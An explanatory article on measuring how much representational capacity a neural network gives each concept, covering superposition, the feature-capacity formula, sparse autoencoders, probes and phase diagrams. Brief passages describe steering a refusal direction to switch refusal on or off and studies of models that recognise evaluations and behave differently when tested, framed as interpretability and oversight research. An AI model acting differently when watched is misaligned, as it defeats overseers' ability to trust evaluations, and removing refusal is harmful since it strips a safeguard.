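# Measuring how much representational capacity a network devotes to each concept

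## Features, directions and shared dimensions

A neural network's representational capacity is how much information its layers can hold about the input being processed. This capacity is limited because each layer has a fixed number of dimensions. A large language model appears to represent many more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so concepts share dimensions, not always equally. Measuring how much capacity each concept takes up is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations rather than its outputs alone.

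### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a fixed-length list of numbers for every token, called the layer's activations. This list is a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Researchers call this the activation space, and its number of dimensions is the layer's width. Each entry in the list is a neuron. Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has 48 layers and a width of 4,096, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

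Four thousand numbers is not a lot for everything a model has to track in a text. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, compares the thousands of dimensions in a layer with the millions of distinct concepts a language model seems to know.

Here, a concept is a property that people have a name for, such as "this text is in French" or "this text is a test". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Concepts and features do not necessarily match. A network can represent a useful property that people have no word for, and it can represent one concept with several features.

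Most work in the field models a feature as a direction in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation vector h as a sum:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of feature 1, and x₁ is how strongly that feature is present in the current input, with 0 meaning absent. One piece of evidence for this picture, recounted by Levine, is Arditi and co-workers' finding that in several chat models a single direction predicts whether the model will decline a request. They could also turn refusal on by adding that direction to the activations, or off by subtracting it.

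Not every feature fits a single direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes representations of days and months that form circles in two dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from such counterexamples that linear features are a useful approximation in some settings, not a law. A measure that assigns each concept one direction has the same limitation.

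To read a feature out of an activation vector, one takes the inner product of the vector and the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. If the feature is present with value 2, the activation vector is (1.2, 1.6), and the inner product is 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, the original value. A second feature with the direction (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to the first, gives −0.96 + 0.96 = 0 on the same vector. Features at right angles therefore don't affect each other's readouts. But a space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions that are all at right angles, so any further feature will affect the readout of at least one other.

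### Two features in one dimension

The smallest possible case shows how features can overlap. A layer of width 1 holds a single number, and there are two features, A and B, each either present or absent. A is stored as +1 and B as −1. Elhage and colleagues analyse this arrangement among others, and Shi and colleagues work through it in detail.

The readout uses a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. It reads out A by applying the ReLU to the stored number, and B by flipping the number's sign before applying the ReLU.

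| Active features | Stored number | Readout for A | Readout for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. When both features are active, they cancel, so the layer holds the same number as it does for an empty input, and no readout could distinguish the two cases. If each feature is active independently with probability p, both are active with probability p². For features that each appear in one input in a hundred, that is one input in ten thousand.

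The alternative is to give A the whole dimension and drop B. The readout for A is then always right, but the readout for B always returns 0, which is wrong whenever B is present. This happens with probability p, so the expected squared error is p. Sharing produces two errors, one per feature, but only with probability p², so its expected squared error is 2p². Sharing therefore has the lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 its error is fifty times smaller.

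In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, which is the false signal that one feature's readout picks up from other active features. In the example, when only A is active, the inner product for B is −1, which the ReLU sets to zero because it is negative. Sparsity, meaning how rarely a feature is active, makes interference tolerable because rarer features are less often active at the same time.

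The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. A linear readout can only rescale the stored number and add a constant. Since A and B contribute equally to the variation in that number, the best linear readout of either feature explains exactly half its variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the share is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99% at p = 0.01. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a feature that a linear method reads badly may still be in the layer, and that a slightly different readout may recover it almost perfectly.

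The same tradeoff exists in more dimensions, but it is less extreme. Levine places five features in a plane, with directions that form a regular pentagon and neighbours 72 degrees apart. If two neighbours are both active with value 1, the inner product for either one is 1.31, and the extra 0.31 is interference from the other. A ReLU alone does not remove this error because it is positive. Subtracting a small constant before the ReLU would remove stray signals of this size, but it would also shrink the true ones.

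The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can use more of these directions when its features are sparser, because the small overlaps between directions add up when many features are active together.

Networks can learn these directions in training, without a designer choosing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. The networks stored only the two most important features when all five were always active, but stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon, when each feature was absent 90% of the time.

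### Why mixed neurons are weak evidence

It is harder to establish whether large language models do the same. People often treat polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as the sign of superposition. Overlapping features produce such neurons, but they can also arise without superposition.

Two features in two dimensions can each have their own neuron, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). If you rotate both directions by 45 degrees, to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), every neuron responds to both features. But the inner product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so each feature still has a full dimension to itself. In a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that its layers read from and add to, no operation singles out the neuron axes, so there is no particular reason to expect features to line up with them.

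Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. The argument from numbers still makes superposition plausible, but measuring how much room a feature has requires comparing feature directions, not just listing what each neuron responds to. In a trained model, unlike in a toy one, nobody knows these directions beforehand.

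### Estimating the directions

The main tool for finding directions without naming them in advance is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small, separate network trained on the model's activations. Its first half turns an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them 0. Its second half multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds the results to approximate the original vector. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the numbers in the list, so the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from few directions. Each entry in the list, with its direction, is called a latent, and the full set of latents is called a dictionary. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs with about 32,000 latents for both a Llama model of width 4,096 and GPT-2, whose width is 768. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, so the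 number of latents is not a count of the model's features. Each latent is only an estimate of a feature, and may represent part of one feature or combine several.

A probe starts with a named concept. Researchers collect activations from inputs that have the property and inputs that lack it, then fit a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to tell them apart. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for the concept of being under evaluation. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference between the activations as the probe's direction. At the best layer of each of the six open-weight models they tried, the inner product with that direction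 ranked a random benchmark question and a random user conversation in the correct order with probability above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. However, *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that a standard probe for this concept relied on the format of the prompt instead of its context.

### What "how much" can mean

Someone monitoring a model during training may want to measure how much of its capacity represents a concept such as "this text is a test". Behavioural tests reveal little about a model that recognises them and acts differently elsewhere. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on the evaluation too often. Repeating an internal measurement on copies of the model saved during training might reveal a change that behavioural tests miss.

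The trouble is that "how much a model devotes to a concept" has at least four meanings, and they come apart.

Capacity can refer to the room a feature has in a layer, meaning how separate its direction is from those of other features. Feature capacity measures this as the fraction of a dimension, from 0 to 1, that the feature receives. But the term is used inconsistently. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that the literature discusses as capacity, including the number of directions per dimension, the number of messages a layer can distinguish and the number of functions it can compute.

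How much a network devotes to a feature can mean how strongly or how often the feature is active. In the one-dimensional layer, A and B have equal room by symmetry. If A is present on one input in ten and B on one in a thousand, their room stays equal, but A accounts for about 99% of the variation in the stored number. Variance can also be unequal for reasons other than frequency. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one simple to compute and one complicated. It computed both correctly on new data, and its final step treated them alike. Yet in the layer just before the output, the simple property explained over 50% of the variance and the complicated one around 5%, so variance was a poor measure of how much each property mattered to the network's task.

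A third meaning is ease of readout, which depends heavily on the readout method. In the earlier ±1 example, a linear method recovers half the variance from the one stored number, and a method with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it.

Finally, only an intervention can establish a direction's effect on behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used an SAE to find the latents that aligned most with the probe's direction. They separately ranked the latents by how sensitive the model's own true-or-false answer was to each one. The top hundred on each list had 12 latents in common. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, while removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. This is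 one probe in one model, but *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly readable in all four models it covers, but in Qwen3 14B the directions that gave a reasonable readout often had only a weak effect on the words the model then predicted.

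## The formula for the fraction of a dimension a feature receives

Feature capacity depends only on the features' directions and lengths. In a toy network, the direction and length of feature i are those of column wᵢ in a weight matrix W, which has one row for each dimension of the layer. The examples so far used columns of length 1, but in a trained network the lengths differ. The longer the column, the further a given amount of the feature moves the activations.

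Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where Σⱼ means a sum over every feature j, including i itself.

Suppose you read feature i by taking the inner product of the activations with wᵢ. If only feature j is present, with value 1, the result is wᵢ·wⱼ. When j is i, this result is the signal, which equals the squared length of wᵢ. When j is any other feature, it is interference. Cᵢ is the squared signal divided by the sum of the squared signal and all the squared interference. Squaring keeps positive and negative interference from cancelling. Cᵢ is 1 when nothing interferes and approaches 0 as interference grows. If wᵢ is all zeros, the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set Cᵢ to 0.

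In a layer of width 1 that stores feature A as +2 and feature B as −1, A's signal is 4 and the interference from B is −2. The formula squares both, so A's capacity is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. B's signal is 1 with the same interference, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The two features share one dimension, and A gets more of it because its column is longer.

### Capacity and dimensionality are the same quantity

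Elhage and colleagues had earlier defined what they called feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ, and ŵᵢ is the unit vector in the same direction. "Toy Models of Superposition" describes the numerator as the extent to which the network represents the feature, and the denominator as the number of features sharing its dimension.

The two formulas look different, but Shi and colleagues give the short algebra that connects them. Dividing wᵢ by its length divides each squared inner product by ‖wᵢ‖², so

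(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)² = (wᵢ·wⱼ)² / ‖wᵢ‖²

Putting this into the denominator of Dᵢ and moving the ‖wᵢ‖² to the top gives

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

And since wᵢ·wᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖², the numerator is (wᵢ·wᵢ)², which makes Dᵢ equal to Cᵢ.

The hat on ŵᵢ is easy to leave out by mistake. Without it, a feature that overlaps with nothing scores 1/‖wᵢ‖² instead of 1, which is 0.25 for a column of length 2 and 4 for a column of length one half. The mistake has no effect when every column has length 1, so a test on regular shapes built from such columns won't reveal it. Anyone comparing published values should check which version the code computes.

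A third form is useful for large layers. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) rewrite the formula using the matrix F = WWᵀ, which has one row and one column per dimension. The denominator of Dᵢ is then ŵᵢᵀFŵᵢ, the sum of the squared lengths of all the features' projections onto feature i's direction. For 100,000 features in a layer of width 4,096, F has about 17 million entries, while a table of every pairwise inner product would have ten billion.

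### Values for regular shapes

When every column has length 1, the numerator is 1 and only the angles matter.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Inner products with the other features | Sum of squares, including the feature itself | Cᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angles | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2, twice | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3, three times | 4/3 | 3/4 |
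| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309, twice; −0.809, twice | 5/2 | 2/5 |

In the pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two features farther away at 144 degrees. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809, and their squares are 0.0955 and 0.6545. The denominator is therefore 1 + 2 × 0.0955 + 2 × 0.6545 = 2.5, and Cᵢ is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The five features receive 5 × 0.4 = 2 dimensions in total, which equals the width of the layer.

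In every row, Cᵢ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Elhage and colleagues found that the features in their trained toy networks cluster at these fractions.

A feature can receive a small fraction of a dimension even when its overlaps with other features are small. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 holds 100,000 features of equal length, spread as evenly as possible. Each feature gets 4,096/100,000, or about 0.04 of a dimension. The typical overlap between two features is only about 0.015, where 1 would mean identical directions, but the formula adds up the squares of almost 100,000 such overlaps for each feature, which makes the fraction low.

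### Why the total cannot exceed the width

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the shares in their toy networks add up to the width under what they call efficient packing. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never exceed the width. The total is also at least 1 unless every column is zero.

For example, the pentagon's inner products form a table with five rows and five columns. Each row is a vector in a five-dimensional space with one axis per feature. The squared cosine of the angle between row i and axis i is the squared entry on that axis divided by the squared length of the row, which equals Cᵢ.

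The features lie in a plane, so each has two coordinates. Every row of the table is a combination of two lists, the features' first coordinates and their second coordinates, so all five rows lie in a single plane within the five-dimensional space. No vector in this plane is closer in angle to axis i than the perpendicular projection of the unit vector along that axis, so Cᵢ is at most the projection's squared length.

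The squared lengths of the five shadows add up to 2. To see why, let a and b be two perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane. The shadow of axis i has squared length aᵢ² + bᵢ². Summing over i gives the squared length of a plus the squared length of b, which is 1 + 1. The five capacities therefore cannot total more than 2. For a layer of width d, the plane becomes a d-dimensional space and the limit becomes d.

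The fractions can add up to less than the number of dimensions. Suppose three features of length 1 lie in a plane, two at right angles and the third halfway between them. The first two get 2/3 each, and the third, which overlaps with both, gets 1/2, for a total of 1.83. If you spread the three features evenly into a triangle, the third rises to 2/3 and the other two stay at 2/3. Capacity is a fixed budget, in which one feature's gain is another's loss, only when the total is at its limit.

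### What a full layer looks like

Scherlis and colleagues proved that when the total capacity equals the width, the features must fall into groups, called blocks, with every feature in one block at right angles to every feature in the others. Within a block, the columns form a tight frame, meaning that the squares of their components along any direction in the block's space add up to the same total, A. The capacity of each feature in the block is then its squared length divided by A.

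*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the triangle as an example, with A = 3/2, which gives the 2/3 in the table. For the pentagon, A = 5/2. For the one-dimensional layer with columns +2 and −1, A = 4 + 1 = 5, and the capacities are 4/5 and 1/5.

Ivanov and colleagues give an example with two blocks in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" are an opposite pair on a line perpendicular to it. The first three features get 2/3 of a dimension each and the other two get 1/2 each, for a total of 3. None of the five gets the 3/5 that an even split would give.

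The capacities in a block must add up to the number of dimensions it spans, which is a whole number, so a small block allows few ways to divide capacity among its features. A single block covering the whole layer allows any division in which no share exceeds 1 and the total equals the layer's width. However, each column's length is then tied to its share, whereas separate blocks can be scaled independently. The bound therefore limits total capacity but does little to determine each feature's share, which depends on how training balances the loss from dropping a feature against the loss from interference.

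### Capacity as a squared correlation

Cᵢ is also the fraction of the variance in feature i's readout that comes from feature i itself, assuming, as Scherlis and colleagues do, that the features are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The readout is the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over all j, where xⱼ is the value of feature j. Its variance is the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all j, and feature i contributes (wᵢ·wᵢ)². Dividing this contribution by the total variance gives Cᵢ, which also equals the squared correlation between the feature's true value and its readout. In a pentagon, 40% of the variance in each readout comes from its own feature and 60% from the other four.

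This holds for one readout, the inner product with wᵢ. Another direction may pick up less interference. Scherlis and colleagues offer an alternative definition that in effect stretches the activation space until the features spread evenly in all directions, then takes the squared length of each column. The result is wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ, provided the features span the whole layer. They suspected, without having checked, that this equals the squared correlation for the best possible linear readout, and a standard calculation from linear regression shows that it does.

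For the three unevenly spread features in the plane, the alternative values are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. They add up to 2 because, under this definition, the total always equals the number of dimensions the features span.

The gap between the definitions can be much wider. If two features lie one degree apart in a plane, each has a Cᵢ of about 1/2, since their columns are nearly identical. The alternative gives each a full dimension, because a readout at right angles to one feature removes its interference with the other. But that readout also keeps less than 2% of the signal, so in practice a little noise would overwhelm it. I wouldn't call either answer wrong, because they assume different ways of reading the features. Scherlis and colleagues leave open which version is more useful in realistic models.

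### Rotation, scale and stretching

Rotating all the columns together leaves every inner product unchanged, so Cᵢ doesn't depend on whether features line up with neurons. Doubling the length of every column also leaves Cᵢ unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by 16. Lengthening a single column does matter, as the layer with +2 and −1 showed.

Stretching or skewing the space can also change Cᵢ. Elhage and colleagues point out that you can apply any invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings, the vectors that stand for its input tokens, and undo it in the weights that follow, without changing what the model computes. Suppose two features have the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the transformation turns the second into (0.71, 0.71). Both capacities drop from 1 to 2/3, while the alternative definition still gives 1. A Cᵢ below 1 therefore doesn't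 prove that the layer has too few dimensions for its features, since this example has two of each.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not depend on how often features occur or on which features occur together. The features of an opposite pair get 1/2 each even when one is far more common than the other. Cᵢ is 1/2 if the two never occur in the same input, in which case a ReLU readout recovers both perfectly. It is also 1/2 if they always occur together with equal strength, in which case they cancel.

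Ivanov and colleagues draw a related distinction between two reasons for features to share dimensions. A network can store "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" in the same dimensions because they almost never appear together. It can also place the days of the week in a shared space because their order is worth representing. The overlap lowers Cᵢ in both cases, even though it is useful structure for the days and an unwanted side effect of shared storage for the unrelated topics.

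The formula also doesn't account for any decoder beyond the plain inner product. In the pentagon, 1.31 of the 1.5 units of squared interference on each feature come from negative inner products, and a ReLU removes those 1.31 units when only one feature is active. In the triangle, all inner products between different features are negative, and Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU then recovers any single active feature exactly.

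When several features are active, the triangle can give different inputs the same vector. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use its three directions to store amounts of red, green and blue. A dark red, with one third of the full amount of red and no green or blue, produces the same vector as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so no decoder could tell them apart. This ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours are ever present, but the capacity is 2/3 in both cases.

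The formula does not include later layers, so a feature can have a whole dimension to itself without affecting the output. Some evidence suggests that the measure is a poor guide to how well a network has learned its task. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) compares a four-layer network trained on 100 examples with one trained on 20,000, and reports that feature dimensionality and performance on new data were not strongly correlated. The task is artificial, so this result alone is weak evidence about language models.

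Column length causes a subtler problem. Suppose one feature has the column (1, 0) and another has (0, 0.001). The columns are at right angles, so the second feature has a capacity of 1 even though it barely moves the activations. If its column tilts by about six degrees, its capacity falls to roughly 0.0001. Scherlis and colleagues observe that as a column shrinks to zero, its capacity ends up near 0 from almost every direction, except when the column lies in a dimension that no other feature uses. They therefore assign a capacity of 0 to a column of zeros.

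A low score is also ambiguous, since the network may have barely learned the feature or may have made it share dimensions with many others. Capacity therefore needs to be reported with column length. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) checks length separately and counts a feature as dropped if its column is shorter than 0.01. Unlike Cᵢ, the result of a fixed threshold depends on the overall scale of the weights, so when scale varies between models it would be safer to compare each column with the typical length in its layer.

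The sum in the denominator runs over all the features, so leaving some out overstates the capacity of the rest. If you knew of only two neighbouring features in a pentagon, you would compute a capacity of 0.91 for each instead of 0.4. Their total of 1.83 is below the width of 2, so you couldn't detect the error from the total. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* makes the same objection in general terms, that one usually doesn't know which input features are relevant.

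### Other quantities called capacity

The other six quantities on Shi and colleagues' list measure some of what Cᵢ leaves out. Of the seven, only feature capacity has a separate value for each feature, while the others describe a whole layer or network. In the table, k is the number of features active at once.

| Quantity | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Directions per dimension | The number of features divided by the width |
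| Feature capacity, Cᵢ | One feature's share of a dimension, given the lengths and overlaps of all the columns |
| Welch bound | The lowest value that the largest overlap between any two directions of length 1 could have |
| Linear-access width | The width needed for one fixed linear readout to recover every allowed combination of k features to a set accuracy; grows roughly with k² |
| Sparse-recovery width | A width that suffices when the decoder searches for a combination of few features that fits the activations; grows roughly with k |
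| Information-theoretic capacity | The number of messages a layer can distinguish at a given numerical precision |
| Computational capacity | The number of functions, from a specified family, that a network of a given size can compute |

These measures can give very different impressions of the same layer. The pentagon has 2.5 directions per dimension, and each feature has a capacity of 0.4. Its largest overlap is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61 for five directions in a plane, even though its capacities add up to the full width. If each of the layer's two numbers can range from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the layer can distinguish about 40,000 messages, however the five features are arranged.

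## Why training gives some features more room than others

The width of a layer limits its total capacity, and training determines how the features divide it. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Scherlis and colleagues treat the resulting division as the solution to an optimization problem, which is to divide the limited capacity among the features so that the loss is as low as possible.

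### The budgeting argument

For a layer with D dimensions, the problem is to find the capacities Cᵢ that minimize the loss, given that each lies between 0 and 1 and their total does not exceed D. The loss also depends on details that the capacities don't determine, such as the lengths of the columns. For each set of capacities, Scherlis and colleagues first choose the details that give the lowest loss, so that the remaining loss depends only on the capacities.

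The analysis relies on two assumptions. The first is that extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss, and the second is that each division of capacity within the limits can be produced by some weight matrix. Under the first assumption, the best network uses all its capacity, so the features' capacities add up to D, the total available. Ivanov and colleagues observed that their trained toy networks used up the available capacity.

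The marginal value of capacity for a feature is the rate at which the loss falls as the feature gets more capacity. Suppose feature A has 0.4 of a dimension and a marginal value of 5, while feature B has 0.6 and a marginal value of 3. Moving 0.01 of a dimension from B to A lowers the loss by about 0.05 through A and raises it by about 0.03 through B. The loss falls by about 0.02 overall, so the original division wasn't optimal. At the optimum, no such trade can help, so all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 have the same marginal value.

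Features at the limits are exceptions. A feature with a capacity of 1 can have a higher marginal value than the rest because its capacity can't increase, and a feature with a capacity of 0 can have a lower one because its capacity can't decrease. The argument would work for any measure of capacity that met the two assumptions, not just this formula for Cᵢ.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

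Equal marginal values are not enough to make sharing optimal. Suppose two identical features, A and B, each have half of the same dimension, and you move a little capacity from B to A.

Suppose features A and B split one dimension equally, their marginal values are equal, and a little capacity moves from B to A. If returns diminish, each further bit of capacity helps less than the one before, so A's marginal value falls below B's. Moving the capacity back is then an improvement, which makes the equal split stable. If returns increase, A's marginal value rises above B's, and moving more capacity to A keeps helping until A has the whole dimension. In that case the equal split is the worst division, even though the marginal values are equal there.

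Features therefore share dimensions only when returns diminish. When returns increase, every feature ends up with either a whole dimension or nothing.

### A model with an exact solution

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analyse a small network whose loss they can write down exactly. Its task is to compute one number from many features:

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + v₃x₃² + …

The coefficient vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The network has D neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up these squares and a constant. Column wᵢ lists the weights from feature i to the D neurons.

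The solution depends on the features' kurtosis, k. For a variable x with mean 0, kurtosis is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². It is high when x is usually close to 0 and occasionally far from it. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature is active with probability p, and its active values are spread evenly over a range centred on 0, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), so sparser features have higher kurtosis.

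Writing nᵢ for the squared length of column wᵢ, the expected squared error is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ nᵢ² (1/Cᵢ − 1)

The first sum is the loss from giving features the wrong coefficients. The second is the loss from interference, which is zero for a feature with a capacity of 1. Only the first sum has a factor that grows with the kurtosis, k. A wrong coefficient on xᵢ² produces an error proportional to how much xᵢ² varies, and its variance is k − 1. Interference produces errors proportional to products such as xᵢxⱼ, whose variance is 1 whatever the kurtosis. Because sparsity raises k, it increases the loss from leaving features out but not the loss from interference.

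With the best column length for each capacity, the marginal value of capacity for feature i is

2 × [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

Capacity appears only in the denominator, where k − 3 multiplies it. Returns therefore diminish when k is above 3, because the denominator grows with capacity, and increase when k is below 3, because it shrinks. The table gives marginal values for a feature of importance 1.

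| Kurtosis | Share of inputs on which the feature is active | At capacity 0 | At capacity 1/2 | At capacity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| 3 | 60% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 20% | 32 | 5.12 | 2 |

When k is above 3, setting the marginal values equal gives the optimal capacities:

Cᵢ = clip( (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3), 0, 1 )

Here "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. λ is the same for every feature and is set so that the capacities add up to D. The features that share dimensions all have a marginal value of 2λ². A feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is above λ, and nothing if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1). When k is 3 or less, the D most important features get one dimension each and the rest get none.

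### Four features in two dimensions

With k = 9, two dimensions, and four features of importance 4, 1, 1 and 0.1, the formula becomes Cᵢ = clip(4vᵢ/(3λ) − 1/3, 0, 1). If feature 1 gets a whole dimension and feature 4 gets nothing, features 2 and 3 share the other dimension. They are equally important, so each gets 1/2, which requires λ = 1.6. The assumption about features 1 and 4 holds at this λ, because feature 1's importance is above 1.6 and feature 4's is below 1.6/4 = 0.4.

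Now raise the importance of feature 3 from 1 to 2 and leave everything else alone. The price λ rises to 2.4.

| Feature | Importance before | Capacity before | Squared length before | Importance after | Capacity after | Squared length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.78 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

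Before the change, one neuron computes 4x₁² and the other can compute 0.8(x₂ + x₃)², which equals 0.8x₂² + 0.8x₃² + 1.6x₂x₃. The target contains no x₂x₃ term, but the error from this term is zero unless features 2 and 3 are both active. Sharing the neuron adds 3.2 to the loss, whereas dropping feature 3 and giving feature 2 the whole neuron would add 8. At a kurtosis of 2, dropping one feature would be better than sharing, because it would add 1 to the loss while the best equal split would add 1.33.

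Feature 2 loses more than half its capacity because a competing feature has become more important, even though feature 2's own importance and frequency stay the same. Someone who measured only feature 2 could easily mistake this for a fall in its importance, so a drop in one feature's capacity is hard to interpret without also measuring the features that share its dimensions.

Feature 1 shows the opposite problem, because its importance could rise from 4 to 40 without changing its own capacity of 1 or any other feature's capacity. Its squared length would rise from 4 to 40, so the change would show up in column length but not in capacity. In the original setting, its importance could also fall to 1.6 before its capacity changed. Feature 4's importance could quadruple to 0.4 while both its capacity and its column length stayed at 0.

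By definition, capacity cannot exceed 1 in any network. Below that ceiling, the tradeoff in capacity between features depends on the model.

### Phase diagrams

A phase diagram shows which outcome occurs under which conditions. The idea comes from physics, where a diagram might show when water is ice, liquid or steam. Here the axes are usually a feature's importance and its sparsity, and the diagram shows whether the network does not represent the feature, represents it in dimensions shared with other features, or gives it a dimension of its own.

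Scherlis and colleagues plotted the capacity given to one of six features in three dimensions as its importance varied, keeping the importance of the other five at 1. At k = 9, their formulas predict that the feature gets no capacity when its importance is below 0.36 and a whole dimension when it is above 1.82, with a gradual rise in between. As k falls to 3, both boundaries move to 1, and the feature jumps from no capacity to a whole dimension as its importance passes that of the others. Networks they trained with three activation functions, including the ReLU, showed the same general pattern.

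Elhage and colleagues had earlier studied networks that compress features and reconstruct them through a ReLU. In their task, a feature's importance is the weight on its squared error, not a coefficient in the target. They compressed two features into one dimension, varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10, and trained ten networks at each setting. The same three outcomes appeared, with sharp boundaries between them.

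The present-or-absent features A and B from the one-dimensional layer described earlier can produce such a boundary. If A's errors have a weight of 1 and B's have a smaller weight, I, then dropping B gives a loss of pI, and storing the two as +1 and −1 gives a loss of p²(1 + I). Sharing is therefore better when p is below I/(1 + I). This limit falls from the earlier 1/2, for equally important features, to about 0.09 when B is a tenth as important as A. If these are the only two arrangements, B's capacity jumps between 0 and 1/2 at the limit. Elhage and colleagues likewise explained their boundaries by comparing the losses of a few candidate arrangements.

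In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the constant that the network adds before the ReLU. He found that part of the boundary is a gradual change in the weights. He also found another arrangement, in which the two weights are nearly equal, at about 0.71 each, when the features are dense and both important. Each feature has a capacity of 1/2 in both this "confused" arrangement and an opposite pair, although a ReLU can separate the features only in the opposite pair.

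When a network represents three features in two dimensions, a feature's share can depend on which two features the network pairs. The network can put the third feature opposite one of the first two, which gives the third half a dimension, or it can put the first two opposite each other, which gives the third a whole dimension.

Scherlis and colleagues compare the two tasks directly and find that their solution for the quadratic model only partly carries over to the reconstruction network. In the reconstruction network, capacity stays close to 1/2 over a large region of the diagram, where features form opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature can keep sharing a dimension even when it is orders of magnitude more important than any other. In the quadratic model, it would have had its own dimension at a much lower importance. A feature's importance can therefore rise while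 its capacity stays at 1/2, just as it can when its capacity is 1.

How often a feature is active also affects how much room it gets. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active on 5% of inputs, and varied the frequency of one. The other four moved away as it became more frequent, leaving it more room, and moved closer as it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed and the other four formed two opposite pairs, leaving no room for the rare feature.

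### Larger toy networks

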